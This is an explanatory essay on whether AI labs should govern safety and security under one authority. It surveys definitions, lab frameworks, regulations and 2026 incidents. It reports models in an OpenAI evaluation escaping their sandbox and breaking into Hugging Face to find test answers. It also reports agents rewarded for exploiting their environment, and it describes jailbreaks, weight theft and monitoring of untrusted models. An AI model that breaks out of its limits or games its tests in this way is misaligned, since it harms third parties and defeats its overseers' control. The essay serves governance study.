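# Should AI labs govern security against adversaries and safety against accidents together?

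## What do safety and security mean at an AI lab?

AI labs are companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A lab has to guard against outsiders who want to copy its models, customers who want to do harm with them, and the models themselves, which sometimes act in ways that nobody at the lab intended. Some of this work is called safety and some is called security. Aviation and nuclear power have long treated the two as separate fields. A lab could do the same, or put both under one authority. The choice is hard to discuss without first defining the two terms, because people who work on AI use them in contradictory ways.

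In engineering, safety usually means protection against unintended harm caused by things like faults, mistakes and unforeseen behaviour. Security is protection against people who deliberately try to steal, sabotage or exploit something. The IAEA's *The Interface Between Safety and Security at Nuclear Power Plants* (2010) also separates accidents from malicious acts. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, instead distinguishes the two by whether a system harms its surroundings, which is a safety problem, or is harmed by them, which is a security problem.

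Safety and security can be distinguished by whether harm is accidental or deliberate, or by whether it flows out of a system or into it. The two tests usually give the same answer. A burst pipe that floods a street is a safety problem by both, and a burglary is a security problem by both. AI produces cases where the tests give different answers, which causes much of the confusion about the two terms.

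### Theft, misuse and misalignment

A model consists mostly of its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Weight theft means copying them without permission. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, treats theft together with misuse. The two are connected because whoever holds a copy can run it where the developer cannot monitor it, and can retrain it until it stops refusing harmful requests. The clearest public example is a leak in March 2023, when the weights of LLaMA, a language model that Meta was then sharing only with researchers it had approved, appeared as a public download on the message board 4chan.

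Misuse is when a person uses a model to cause harm. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) summarised a Wall Street Journal investigation into people who, in the summer of 2025, had asked OpenAI's chatbot how to make bioweapons and poisons. OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the questions concerned poisons. Asking such a question does not itself cause harm, but these users got answers from a service that was open to them, without having to break into anything.

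A model is misaligned when it pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers did not intend. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit software flaws, with some safeguards switched off. OpenAI intended the models to stay inside an isolated environment, but they got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes dangerous actions "that no human directed". Nobody had tried to train this behaviour, though training may have encouraged it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents in one training run learned to probe and exploit their environment when their proper tools failed, and were sometimes rewarded for it.

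### How the two fields differ

*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest comparison of the two fields. It describes four differences: what each field protects, what threat it assumes, how it frames its problem, and how governments and courts handle it.

They agree with Khlaaf about what safety and security each protect. Safety protects the world from the system, as when engineers try to keep a self-driving car from hitting pedestrians. Security protects the system itself, including its training data and its ability to work as designed. This difference explains a long-running dispute about jailbreaks, which are inputs crafted to get a model past its refusals. Critics of jailbreak research make a safety argument, that the bomb-making instructions a jailbroken model gives are too naive and impractical to endanger anyone.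 A security researcher can reply that the refusal mechanism is part of the system and an outsider has broken it, which is a failure even if the instructions are useless. The same vulnerability will matter more in a model that knows more.

The threats differ too. People working on safety mostly assume that harm will come from badly specified goals or conditions the designers did not foresee, not from an opponent, while people working on security assume an opponent who studies the defences and adapts. The same measure can therefore succeed in one field and fail in the other. Qi and colleagues write that training a model to refuse harmful requests reduces accidental harm, even though determined attackers get around it. They also acknowledge that it is not obvious whether people count as adversaries when they feed a chatbot hostile inputs out of curiosity or for fun, as users did with Microsoft's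 Tay in 2016.

Governments have long treated safety and security separately. In aviation, safety covers aircraft standards and flying procedures, while security covers passenger screening and reinforced cockpit doors and needs different experts and funding. Rules written for safety do not reliably cover security. American medical device makers already had a risk-management regime for safety, but the Food and Drug Administration still found it necessary to issue separate cybersecurity guidance in 2014, and Congress passed a law on medical device cybersecurity in 2022.

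Liability may also differ. In the United States, a company that released a model with no safeguards could be liable for the resulting harm. If it had followed best practice and a user defeated the safeguards, a court might decide that the user's act broke the chain of causation. Qi and colleagues heavily qualify this argument because the law on AI is unsettled and there is no agreed best practice.

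Chinese (*anquan*) and Russian (*bezopasnost*) each have one word for both safety and security, so a proposed treaty on "AI safety" may cover less, or more, than the other side thinks. English speakers have two words but still switch between them. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, stressing national security and criminal misuse. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) takes the renaming as evidence that the choice between the two terms affects how an institution's purpose is defined.

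### Expected loss and worst-case loss

The difference in framing needs some arithmetic. A safety engineer typically tries to minimise expected loss. If failure *i* has probability $p_i$ and does harm $h_i$, then

$$\text{expected loss} = \sum_i p_i h_i .$$

A security engineer cannot rely on those probabilities, because an attacker chooses which failure happens. The aim is to pick the defence *d* that leaves the smallest loss *L* when the attacker responds with the most damaging attack *a*:

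$$\min_d \max_a L(d,a).$$

Qi and colleagues illustrate the difference between safety and security with a fault that might occur by chance once in a million uses. An attacker who controls what triggers the fault can exploit it every time. If each occurrence did $1 million of damage, the expected loss from ordinary use would be $1 per use, or $1,000 over a thousand uses. An attacker who knew the trigger would do $1 billion of damage in the same number of uses. If engineers made the accidental trigger ten times rarer, the expected loss from ordinary use would fall to ten cents per use, but the attacker could still do $1 billion of damage because the trigger would still exist and the attacker would still know it.

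The formulas can also rank problems in opposite orders. Suppose another fault occurs once in a hundred uses and costs $500 each time. Its expected loss is $5 per use, so the safety engineer repairs it before the one-in-a-million fault. The security engineer compares $500 per attack with $1 million per attack and starts with the rare fault. Both are right by their own measure, and separate departments would each follow their own ranking, but a department with one budget has to choose. If it chooses the same ranking every time, the result is priority capture, in which one function of a combined body takes the attention, money or staff that the other needs.

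The distinction is less tidy in practice. Security teams also estimate likelihoods, as the common scoring systems for software flaws require, and safety engineers also consider rare disasters. Both formulas are also hard to apply to AI. Khlaaf points out that a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. An engineer can measure how often a relay fails, but nobody can determine a language model's failure rate from its design, so the $p_i$ are largely guesses.

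Another weakness of the worst-case formula is that it gives no natural place to stop. *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) contrasts it with the international standard ISO/IEC Guide 51, which defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, judged by the current values of society. Under that definition, work on safety can stop, at least for a while, when the remaining risk is tolerable, but against an opponent who keeps adapting, the system's owner simply has to decide what is good enough. Improving one measure also sometimes worsens the other. For example, training a model on simulated attacks improves its worst case but can make it less accurate on ordinary inputs.

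### Where misuse and misalignment fall

Weight theft is easy to classify. It is deliberate, it harms the lab, and every classification scheme that mentions it puts it under security. Misuse is also deliberate, but it harms outsiders, so it counts as security when classified by intent and as safety when classified by the direction of harm. Qi and colleagues accept that misuse involves both. Safety researchers train a model to refuse to help a poisoner. A poisoner who is refused will try to trick the model, and someone then has to defend the refusal mechanism, which is security work.

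To draw a cleaner boundary, *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) separates the two by intent alone. It defines AI safety as a system's capacity to avoid causing unintended harm, and AI security as its resilience against intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. The paper compares this distinction to protecting a message sent over a noisy line. A checksum, a short number computed from the message, reveals accidental corruption. It is useless against a forger, who alters the message and computes a new checksum to match, so the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key.

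Misuse can then be a safety failure, as when a patient relies on a chatbot's wrong medical advice, or a security failure, as when an attacker manipulates a chatbot into writing malicious code. Misaligned objectives fall under safety because nobody intended them.

A single test of hostile intent is quicker to apply than the four differences in Qi and colleagues, and it leaves fewer borderline cases. But it does not quite fit the definition that goes with it. Someone who asks a chatbot for a poison recipe to kill a neighbour has hostile intent, so the case counts as security, even though that person has not attacked the model's data, algorithms or operations and the danger is to the neighbour.

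Other writers distinguish safety from security differently. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025), from the chipmaker NVIDIA, classes misuse as a security problem. Cisco (2025), the network equipment company, includes protection from "unauthorized use" in its definition of AI security, which would cover misuse by an intruder but not obviously misuse by a paying customer. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, include both malicious use and loss of control over AI under "safety".

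*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) argues that people apply the two labels inconsistently because whether a rule counts as safety or security depends on the source of risk they have in mind, not the rule's wording. For example, someone worried about mistakes would call "The agent must not delete customer records" a safety rule, while someone worried about intruders would call it a security rule.

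Misalignment, unlike misuse, is unintended in origin, so it counts as safety by Lin and colleagues' test, but the behaviour can look exactly like an attack. Hugging Face could not tell at first that its intruder was a model being evaluated. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it responded as any company would to a break-in, by revoking credentials, hiring forensic specialists and going to law enforcement. The same models also compromised part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, so the harm was not limited to outsiders.

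The risk calculation also changes when the program being tested can search for flaws and keeps trying. It could find a flaw in its isolated test environment that is too obscure for ordinary software to hit by accident. The worst-case formula therefore fits better, even without a human attacker.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), defines categories of risk by who the adversary is. In misuse the adversary is the user, and in misalignment it is the AI, which knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. The researchers use "knowingly" broadly enough to include something like an instinctive bias. They call harms with no adversary mistakes, and expect ordinary safety engineering to handle them. Their first defence against misalignment is better training. Their second, taken from computer security, is to treat the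 model as an untrusted insider, limiting its access and monitoring its actions. They also describe a case that doesn't fit a single category, in which a misaligned model recruits a malicious person to help copy its weights out of the lab.

Misuse and misalignment are still different problems. A model that reliably does what people want is also more useful to people who want to do something terrible, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse* that many current techniques for reducing misalignment plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse.

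Fixing misalignment does not make a system safe, because a system can do exactly what its designers intended and still hurt someone. For this reason, Khlaaf objects to treating alignment and safety as equivalent. In her example, the designers of a self-driving car want it to get into the right lane before a turn, but a separate safety requirement forbids it from making other drivers brake or swerve hard in the process.

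### What a lab could merge, and who checks

Merging means putting safety and security under one authority. A lab can do this at any of five levels, and it can merge them at one level without merging them at the others.

| Level | What merging means there |
|---|---|
| Board | One committee of directors oversees both functions |
| Executive | One senior manager answers for both and settles disputes over money and staff |
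| Written policy | One document sets the rules and safeguards for theft, misuse and misalignment |
| Staff | The same people, or teams in one department, do both kinds of work |
| Incident reporting | Accidents, attacks and near misses go into one system |

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Merging safety and security governance conflicts with need-to-know at two levels, staff and incident reporting. Need-to-know is the security rule that information goes only to people whose work requires it.

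Even a lab that governs safety and security entirely separately has to manage decisions in which a measure taken for one affects the other. For example, giving more researchers direct access to a model's weights may help them find dangerous behaviour, but it also increases the number of people who could copy the weights.

Titles are a poor guide to how a lab divides responsibility for safety and security. In its first statement on the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI (2026) mentioned a Safety and Security Committee, and its update a week later also mentioned a Safety Advisory Group. An outsider cannot tell from the names alone which of them decides what.

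Who writes the rules and who checks them is a separate question from how far to merge safety and security. A lab could run both as one department and have outsiders do the checking, or keep two departments and let each check its own work. In the strict sense, independent oversight means checking by people who neither run the operation nor wrote the rules they check.

Much of current practice falls short of that standard. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025 for managing the risks of their most capable models. Singhal complains that developers both set the thresholds in these frameworks and judge whether their own safeguards are sufficient. He concludes that the frameworks are really security, because they enforce a boundary that the owner drew and do not show that the remaining risk is acceptable to society. Readers can doubt that label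 and still accept his complaint that developers judge their own safeguards.

Shah and colleagues recommend keeping the red team, the people who attack a model to test its safeguards, separate from those who build the safeguards, so that the two groups do not share blind spots. This separation is only partial if both groups work for the same company. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI went further and worked with two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, which investigated the models' behaviour and published their own report.

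## Who at AI labs governs theft, misuse and misalignment?

OpenAI and Anthropic each have one written policy that covers theft of model weights, misuse and misalignment, and the people who approve a release have to consider all three. The two companies differ in who approves releases and how early the board gets involved. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI also have policies that cover theft and at least one of the other two risks, but they disclose less about who applies them.

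### Boards and executives

OpenAI has joined safety and security most clearly at board level. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company that builds and sells the models. The Foundation's board has a Safety and Security Committee, which the Foundation says governs safety and security practices "across all of OpenAI", including the company.

The committee started in 2024 as an advisory body that included OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Fortune (2024) reported that Altman left that September, when the committee gained the authority to supervise safety evaluations of new models and delay launches until OpenAI had dealt with the committee's concerns. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The other members were Quora chief executive Adam D'Angelo, the lawyer Nicole Seligman, and the retired general Paul Nakasone,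 who had run US Cyber Command.

OpenAI restructured in October 2025 and gave its new for-profit company its own board. In an agreement with California's attorney general, OpenAI committed to putting safety and security decisions ahead of financial considerations. Kolter is not on the company's board, but he can observe all its meetings and see the information it receives about AI safety. He told Fortune (2025) that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had.

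Paul Christiano has joined the committee since then. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He also advises the US government body that evaluates frontier models, and will recuse himself there from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. With Nakasone and Christiano, the committee has had members from both security and safety, which a merged body needs to question staff in both fields.

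Below the board, the main document is OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, whose second version dates from April 2025. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, recommends what safeguards a model needs. It can recommend approving a deployment, testing further or strengthening the protections, according to OpenAI's announcement of that version. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and the board committee oversees the decision, so either of them can stop a release but the advisory group cannot do so by itself.

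Anthropic assesses security, safeguards against misuse, and alignment in a single Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026). Staff experts draft the report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment can go ahead.

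Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for carrying out the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, reviewing major contracts and making sure that the work gets enough resources. Of all the posts in the labs' published frameworks, this one comes closest to a single executive responsible for governing theft, misuse and misalignment. But the officer shares the final decision with the chief executive, and the policy has no rule for resolving disagreements between them. Security may also have its own line of authority. In plans published in October 2024, Anthropic described an Executive Risk Council that would oversee its security programmes.

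Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust normally learn of a decision after the two executives have made it. The Trust is a group of outsiders who have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. The board and the Trust must both approve the report, however, when Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by marginal risk, the argument that its model adds little to the danger competitors' models already pose. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* also points out this exception. In April 2026 Anthropic also gave the Trust the power to request an outside review and approve the choice of reviewers.

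On paper, OpenAI's directors can intervene before a launch, while Anthropic's usually have to reverse a decision or replace the person who made it. The two frameworks don't show how often either board has used these powers.

The other four companies' 2025 frameworks are less detailed about this. The February version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* listed three internal councils that might approve the plan for a model nearing a dangerous capability, but did not specify which made the final decision. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* leaves the final decision to the executive officers in charge of AI governance, or their delegates. It mentions board oversight but doesn't name the committee responsible. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* lets a "leadership team" approve a release, and covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons but not misalignment. xAI, which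 is now part of SpaceX, covers both malicious use and loss of control in its *Risk Management Framework*, but divides responsibility by providing for a separate "risk owner" for each area.

| Lab | Board | Who approves a release | Levels at which safety and security are joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee, which can delay a launch | Company leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Board, written policy |
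| Anthropic | Full board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Executive (in part), written policy |
| Google DeepMind | No committee named | Internal councils | Written policy |
| Microsoft | No committee named | Executive officers or their delegates | Written policy |
| Meta | No committee named | A leadership team | Written policy, for theft and misuse only |
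| xAI | No committee named | Not stated | Written policy |

### How a model's capabilities determine its security

All these frameworks work in roughly the same way. The lab tests what a model can do, and if its capabilities cross a threshold, the lab has to protect the model better against theft, since a thief can remove its safeguards. Safety evaluations can therefore create work for the security department, even at a lab where the safety and security departments are otherwise separate.

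Several labs measure security on the scale in RAND's report on model weights. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and malicious employees. Level 4 should stop most operations by the leading state agencies, and level 5 should stop even their top-priority ones. Google DeepMind's framework, as revised in September 2025, recommends level 2 for a model that could give significant help with weapons of mass destruction or serious cyberattacks. It recommends level 3 for a model that could greatly speed up AI research and level 4 for one that could automate it.

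Microsoft uses descriptions of attackers instead of numbers. A model rated "high" risk needs protection from most cybercrime groups and from insiders. A "critical" one needs the strongest safeguards available, and Microsoft acknowledges that security practice must improve before it can protect such a model. When a model reaches Meta's critical threshold, Meta stops development and limits access to a small number of experts. xAI's stated standard is to keep its most important model information from a motivated thief who doesn't work for a state.

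Anthropic's policy lists in separate columns what the company plans to do and what it thinks the whole industry should do. The first threshold is a model that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science background make a known chemical or biological weapon. For such models, Anthropic promises to maintain its "ASL-3" protections, which include filters on what users ask and what the model answers, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and controls on access to the weights.

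The second threshold is reached when a model could replace the scarce specialists needed to design a new weapon. The industry column lists security roughly in line with RAND's level 4. In its own column, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more kinds of use. These standards differ on insiders, because Anthropic narrowed ASL-3 security in May 2025 so that it no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, while RAND's scale includes protection against insiders from level 3 upwards.

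Earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to reducing its own risks to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Anthropic (2026) dropped that commitment in a rewrite announced on 24 February, arguing that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. That may be right about the industry as a whole, but without the commitment, passing a threshold no longer obliges Anthropic to reach the level of security it says that threshold requires.

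Misalignment has its own threshold, which covers models that people rely on heavily and that have enough access and autonomy to carry out sabotage. Several of the recommended measures, such as dividing up internal systems, restricting what the model can reach and reviewing its code, come from computer security. For models that can automate research, Anthropic plans a state it calls "eyes on everything", in which a single monitoring system would log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats, worrying behaviour by human or AI insiders, and training that departs from the company's published principles.

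OpenAI has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. According to the analysis *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, High capability in biology or chemistry calls for security controls and, if OpenAI releases the model outside the company, safeguards against misuse. Only the cyber category triggers safeguards against misalignment. The analysis expresses moderate concern about where OpenAI set the thresholds, especially for cyber, and notes that the framework did not yet specify how to respond to Critical capabilities.

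In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had Critical cyber capability, according to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI tightened encryption and other protections for the weights, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. It also began monitoring every agentic use of the model, including training, for risky actions and misalignment. Anything a monitor finds triggers a security response.

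One test result thus led to measures against theft and misalignment at the same time, which a merged policy should make possible. But the announcement uses "we" throughout, so readers cannot tell whether the leadership, the advisory group or the board committee ordered the pause, or whether they disagreed about it.

Eleven days later, OpenAI had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward, and was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the original framework, written largely in 2023, obsolete for models that can hack autonomously. Under the new controls, safety and research staff have 30 minutes to confirm that a security alert is a false alarm, or the process stops. OpenAI said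 the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers.

### Teams and reorganisations

The 30-minute rule requires safety, research and security staff to work together quickly, but OpenAI does not formally put all three in one department. Its biggest reorganisation of 2026 merged safety with research. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported on 11 July that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, was leaving and that a new vice president would lead the combined teams. The stated reason was to bring safety into model development earlier (24matins, *Un départ stratégique secoue l'équipe sécurité d'OpenAI*, 2026).

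There is a good argument for merging research and safety, because safety staff who see a model only shortly before launch can do little about how OpenAI trained it. But the merger does nothing to bring safety and security together, and it creates a problem that merging those two would not. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, describes a new post in which one executive runs both the research teams and the safety teams. The people who judge whether a model is safe now report to the same person as the people who build it.

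A month later there was a dispute about whether another team still existed. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) repeated the report. OpenAI said that the team remained, according to an update to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Both accounts might be partly true if OpenAI moved people and kept the name. Either way, the framework can stay the same on paper while the staff who do the testing move elsewhere.

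Security at OpenAI has its own programme, standards and advisers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) describes an Information Security and Privacy Program that follows international information security standards and protects weights, training data and customer data. The framework also mentions separate response plans for AI safety incidents and cybersecurity incidents. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* lists the head of safety systems, the chief information security officer and the general counsel among those who can propose changes to the framework. If that is accurate, safety and security had separate heads in May, and one framework covered both.

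OpenAI has also sought outside advice on security. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk*, reported in December 2025 that the company would set up a Frontier Risk Council of experienced cyber defenders and security practitioners. The council is advisory, so it adds expertise without changing who makes decisions.

Anthropic's public documents describe its plans in more detail than its departments. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, and the first three correspond closely to theft, misalignment and misuse. The roadmap does not specify whether these three kinds of work belong to one department or three. Anthropic shares the roadmap with all full-time staff, the board and the Trust, and publishes a redacted version. It treats the goals as public targets on which it will grade itself, not as firm commitments.

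This gap is common to all six companies. Their frameworks describe how decisions are escalated but give much less detail about who does the work. For example, readers usually cannot find out which team defends a model's refusals against jailbreaks, who sets that team's budget or whom it calls in an emergency at night.

### What outside rules require

European, Californian and federal rules all affect how a lab organises this work, but none of them requires a single department for safety and security. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is the most detailed. Companies can follow it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign at all.

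The chapter merges safety and security in written policy by requiring a company to have one framework that covers both. The company must also assign four kinds of responsibility for severe risks: overseeing them, managing them, supporting and monitoring that management, and checking that it works. It must divide these duties among its board or a similar independent body, its executives, its operational teams, and any internal or external checkers it has. Those people must have enough authority, staff and money. A lab could comply with one officer for both safety and security or a separate chief for each, as long as it is clear who is responsible for what.

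METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, based its template for developers, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), mainly on this chapter. The template is written from the point of view of an imaginary company, with placeholders for the parts that each developer must fill in. A template like this makes it easier to write a merged policy, but a company can adopt one without changing who reports to whom.

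California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Among other things, the framework must explain how the company secures unreleased weights against theft and tampering, how it handles the risk that a model used internally will get around human oversight, and how internal governance ensures that all this is done. The law therefore also puts theft and misalignment in one document, but the company chooses its own committees and officers. Both the law and the EU code require companies to report incidents.

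OpenAI meets both the EU's and California's rules with its Frontier Governance Framework, which covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and has a separate chapter on security. OpenAI says that its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach, including where its practices go beyond the law. The two policies overlap but define catastrophic risk differently. According to Blockport, OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for compliance in the EU and OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible in California.

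The White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers organisation in more detail than SB 53 does, although it is only two pages long and voluntary. "Super intelligence" in the title means AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. Microsoft did not sign it.

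Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also make sure that models do not hack into systems or reach them in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
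3. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The accord had no deadlines until early December, when the companies agreed dates with the administration's AI task force, which Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs. By 31 December 2026 each company should form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to have held a meeting of its independent board committee. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their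 work.

The accord separates running the controls from checking them more clearly than most of the labs' own frameworks do. For instance, Anthropic commissions a yearly outside review of its scaling policy, but that review covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the results were good. An auditor under the accord would have to judge whether the controls work. Anthropic may also need a new committee, because its policy gives oversight to the full board and the Trust. OpenAI already has such a committee, though it belongs to the Foundation's board rather than the company's.

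The accord may put little pressure on AI companies. Trump called it morally binding and said that the companies should police themselves, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes its terms similarly. The companies hire their own auditors. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, so a company that misses a deadline risks embarrassment and perhaps the administration's displeasure.

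The accord's controls cover misuse and misalignment, but Mascellino's summary of the four layers does not mention stolen weights. A company could meet all the deadlines with a board committee that hears about dangerous capabilities and escaping models, while its chief information security officer reports on theft to someone else.

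## What is gained by governing these risks together?

Outside rules push labs to write one policy for safety and security, but leave open whether one person or department should run both. There are three main arguments that one should. Safeguards against misuse depend on keeping the model's weights secret. When the two are run separately, nobody may be in charge of an event that is partly an accident and partly an attack. And many controls work against hackers, dishonest employees and misbehaving models alike.

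All three are good reasons for safety and security staff to talk to each other. They support a single body only if talking isn't enough because someone needs authority over both functions. Every lab's chief executive already has that authority, so the question is whether the lab also needs someone lower down who has it and has more time to use it.

### Safeguards depend on secure weights

If someone steals a model's weights, the lab also loses most of its protections against misuse, because the thief can run the model without the lab's filters and retrain it to stop refusing. Qi and colleagues describe the general pattern as a causal chain in which an attacker breaks some part of the system's security and the system then harms people outside it. They conclude that security is often a precondition for safety, though not every breach leads to harm.

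The thief might not have to retrain the model. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, lists the kinds of models that labs keep for their own use. "Helpful-only" models have no built-in safeguards, and staff use them in safety evaluations. Researchers train "model organisms" to misbehave, for example by pretending to be aligned, so that they can study the behaviour. Labs also train some models on data such as biological research to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make them. Safety research therefore produces some of the models that a lab would least want stolen.

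A small variant made for one research project may never go through the capability tests that determine how well a lab protects a model. Under OpenAI's framework, a helpful-only model somewhat below the Critical threshold might get no extra protection during development, even if it is more dangerous than the version OpenAI sells.

The essay proposes an inventory of all internal models and an automated process for picking out those that need full evaluation. A risk assessment would then consider what could happen if someone stole the model, if an attacker tampered with it, or if the model itself acted against the company. The essay estimates that security at the leading labs is now at about level 3 on RAND's scale, and proposes roughly level 4 as the minimum for riskier internal models.

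None of this requires a single department. A hospital depends on the electricity company but does not have to run it. Safety staff need to tell security staff which models exist and what they can do, and security staff need to tell them how likely a theft is. A written policy can require both groups to share this information.

Dependence is a better argument for joint control of the budget. Suppose a terrorist group has a 4% chance in a given year of getting dangerous help from a lab's model by stealing the weights and a 1% chance of getting it by tricking the public version, for a total of about 5%. If the team responsible for refusals halves the second risk, the total falls to about 4.5%. If the same money would have halved the risk of theft, the total would have fallen to about 3%.

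These numbers are invented, and a real lab would struggle to estimate them. But the refusals team could truthfully report that it had halved the risk it was responsible for, and it would have no reason to notice that the money could have done more elsewhere. Someone has to compare the two and be able to move the money. A chief executive can do this in principle, but probably not often or in much detail.

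The dependence is also far from complete. Securing the weights does not stop a paying customer from getting past a model's refusals, and it would not have kept OpenAI's models out of Hugging Face.

### Events that fit two categories

If one team handles accidents and another handles attacks, each may assume that the other is responsible for a case that is hard to classify. Several incidents in 2026 were hard to classify, although there is no public evidence that any of them went wrong because two teams each left it to the other.

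Anthropic had two security failures in March 2026 that involved no attacker. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes how a misconfigured content management system (software for publishing web pages) revealed information about a model called Mythos Preview before Anthropic intended. Later that month the company accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool.

The March exposures revealed Anthropic's own secrets, so they were security failures if classified by who was harmed. But they were caused by mistakes, which safety engineers study. A security team looking for an intruder would have found none, and the obvious remedies, such as safer default settings or a second person checking before publication, come from accident prevention. Ordinary security departments also deal with misconfigured systems all the time, however. The exposures are a good reason for those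 departments to learn from safety engineers, but they only weakly support creating a new body.

Anthropic's next reported lapse did involve intruders. In April, on the day the company began a limited release of Mythos Preview, an unauthorised group reportedly reached the model through access Anthropic had given a contractor. The weak point was between the company and a supplier, and merging safety with security would not have changed that.

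The theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 is a more complicated case. American law enforcement agencies blamed a North Korean group called TraderTraitor (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*), and North Korea denied it. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published on 30 October, suggested that the attackers might have used an engineer's compromised laptop.

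The company's fuller report four days later described a much longer operation, which Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, summarised:

1. In June an engineer on the team responsible for Binance's wallets, which hold its cryptocurrency, downloaded a developer tool that the attackers had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and reset his passwords, but the attackers had already learned what he did and whom he worked with.
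2. In September they contacted another engineer, who was looking for a new job, on behalf of a company that did not exist. After several interviews, including a video call with its supposed chief executive, he downloaded a coding test that contained malware.
3. On 20 October they used his computer, together with one of Binance's internal AI tools, to take control of the systems of two wallet developers.
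4. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script on the service that authorises payments from the wallets. They emptied five wallets of one currency within four minutes, then moved on to others.

Ori Segal, who runs a cybersecurity company, told The Jerusalem Post that the AI tool was the only new element in the hack (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*). The attackers did not need a model for any of the other steps.

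Binance is not an AI lab, but staff at AI labs also use AI tools on internal systems. People who test such a tool for safety may check whether it gives harmful answers, and people who defend laptops look for malware. Somebody also has to ask what an intruder who has taken over an employee's computer could do with the tool, even if it works exactly as designed.

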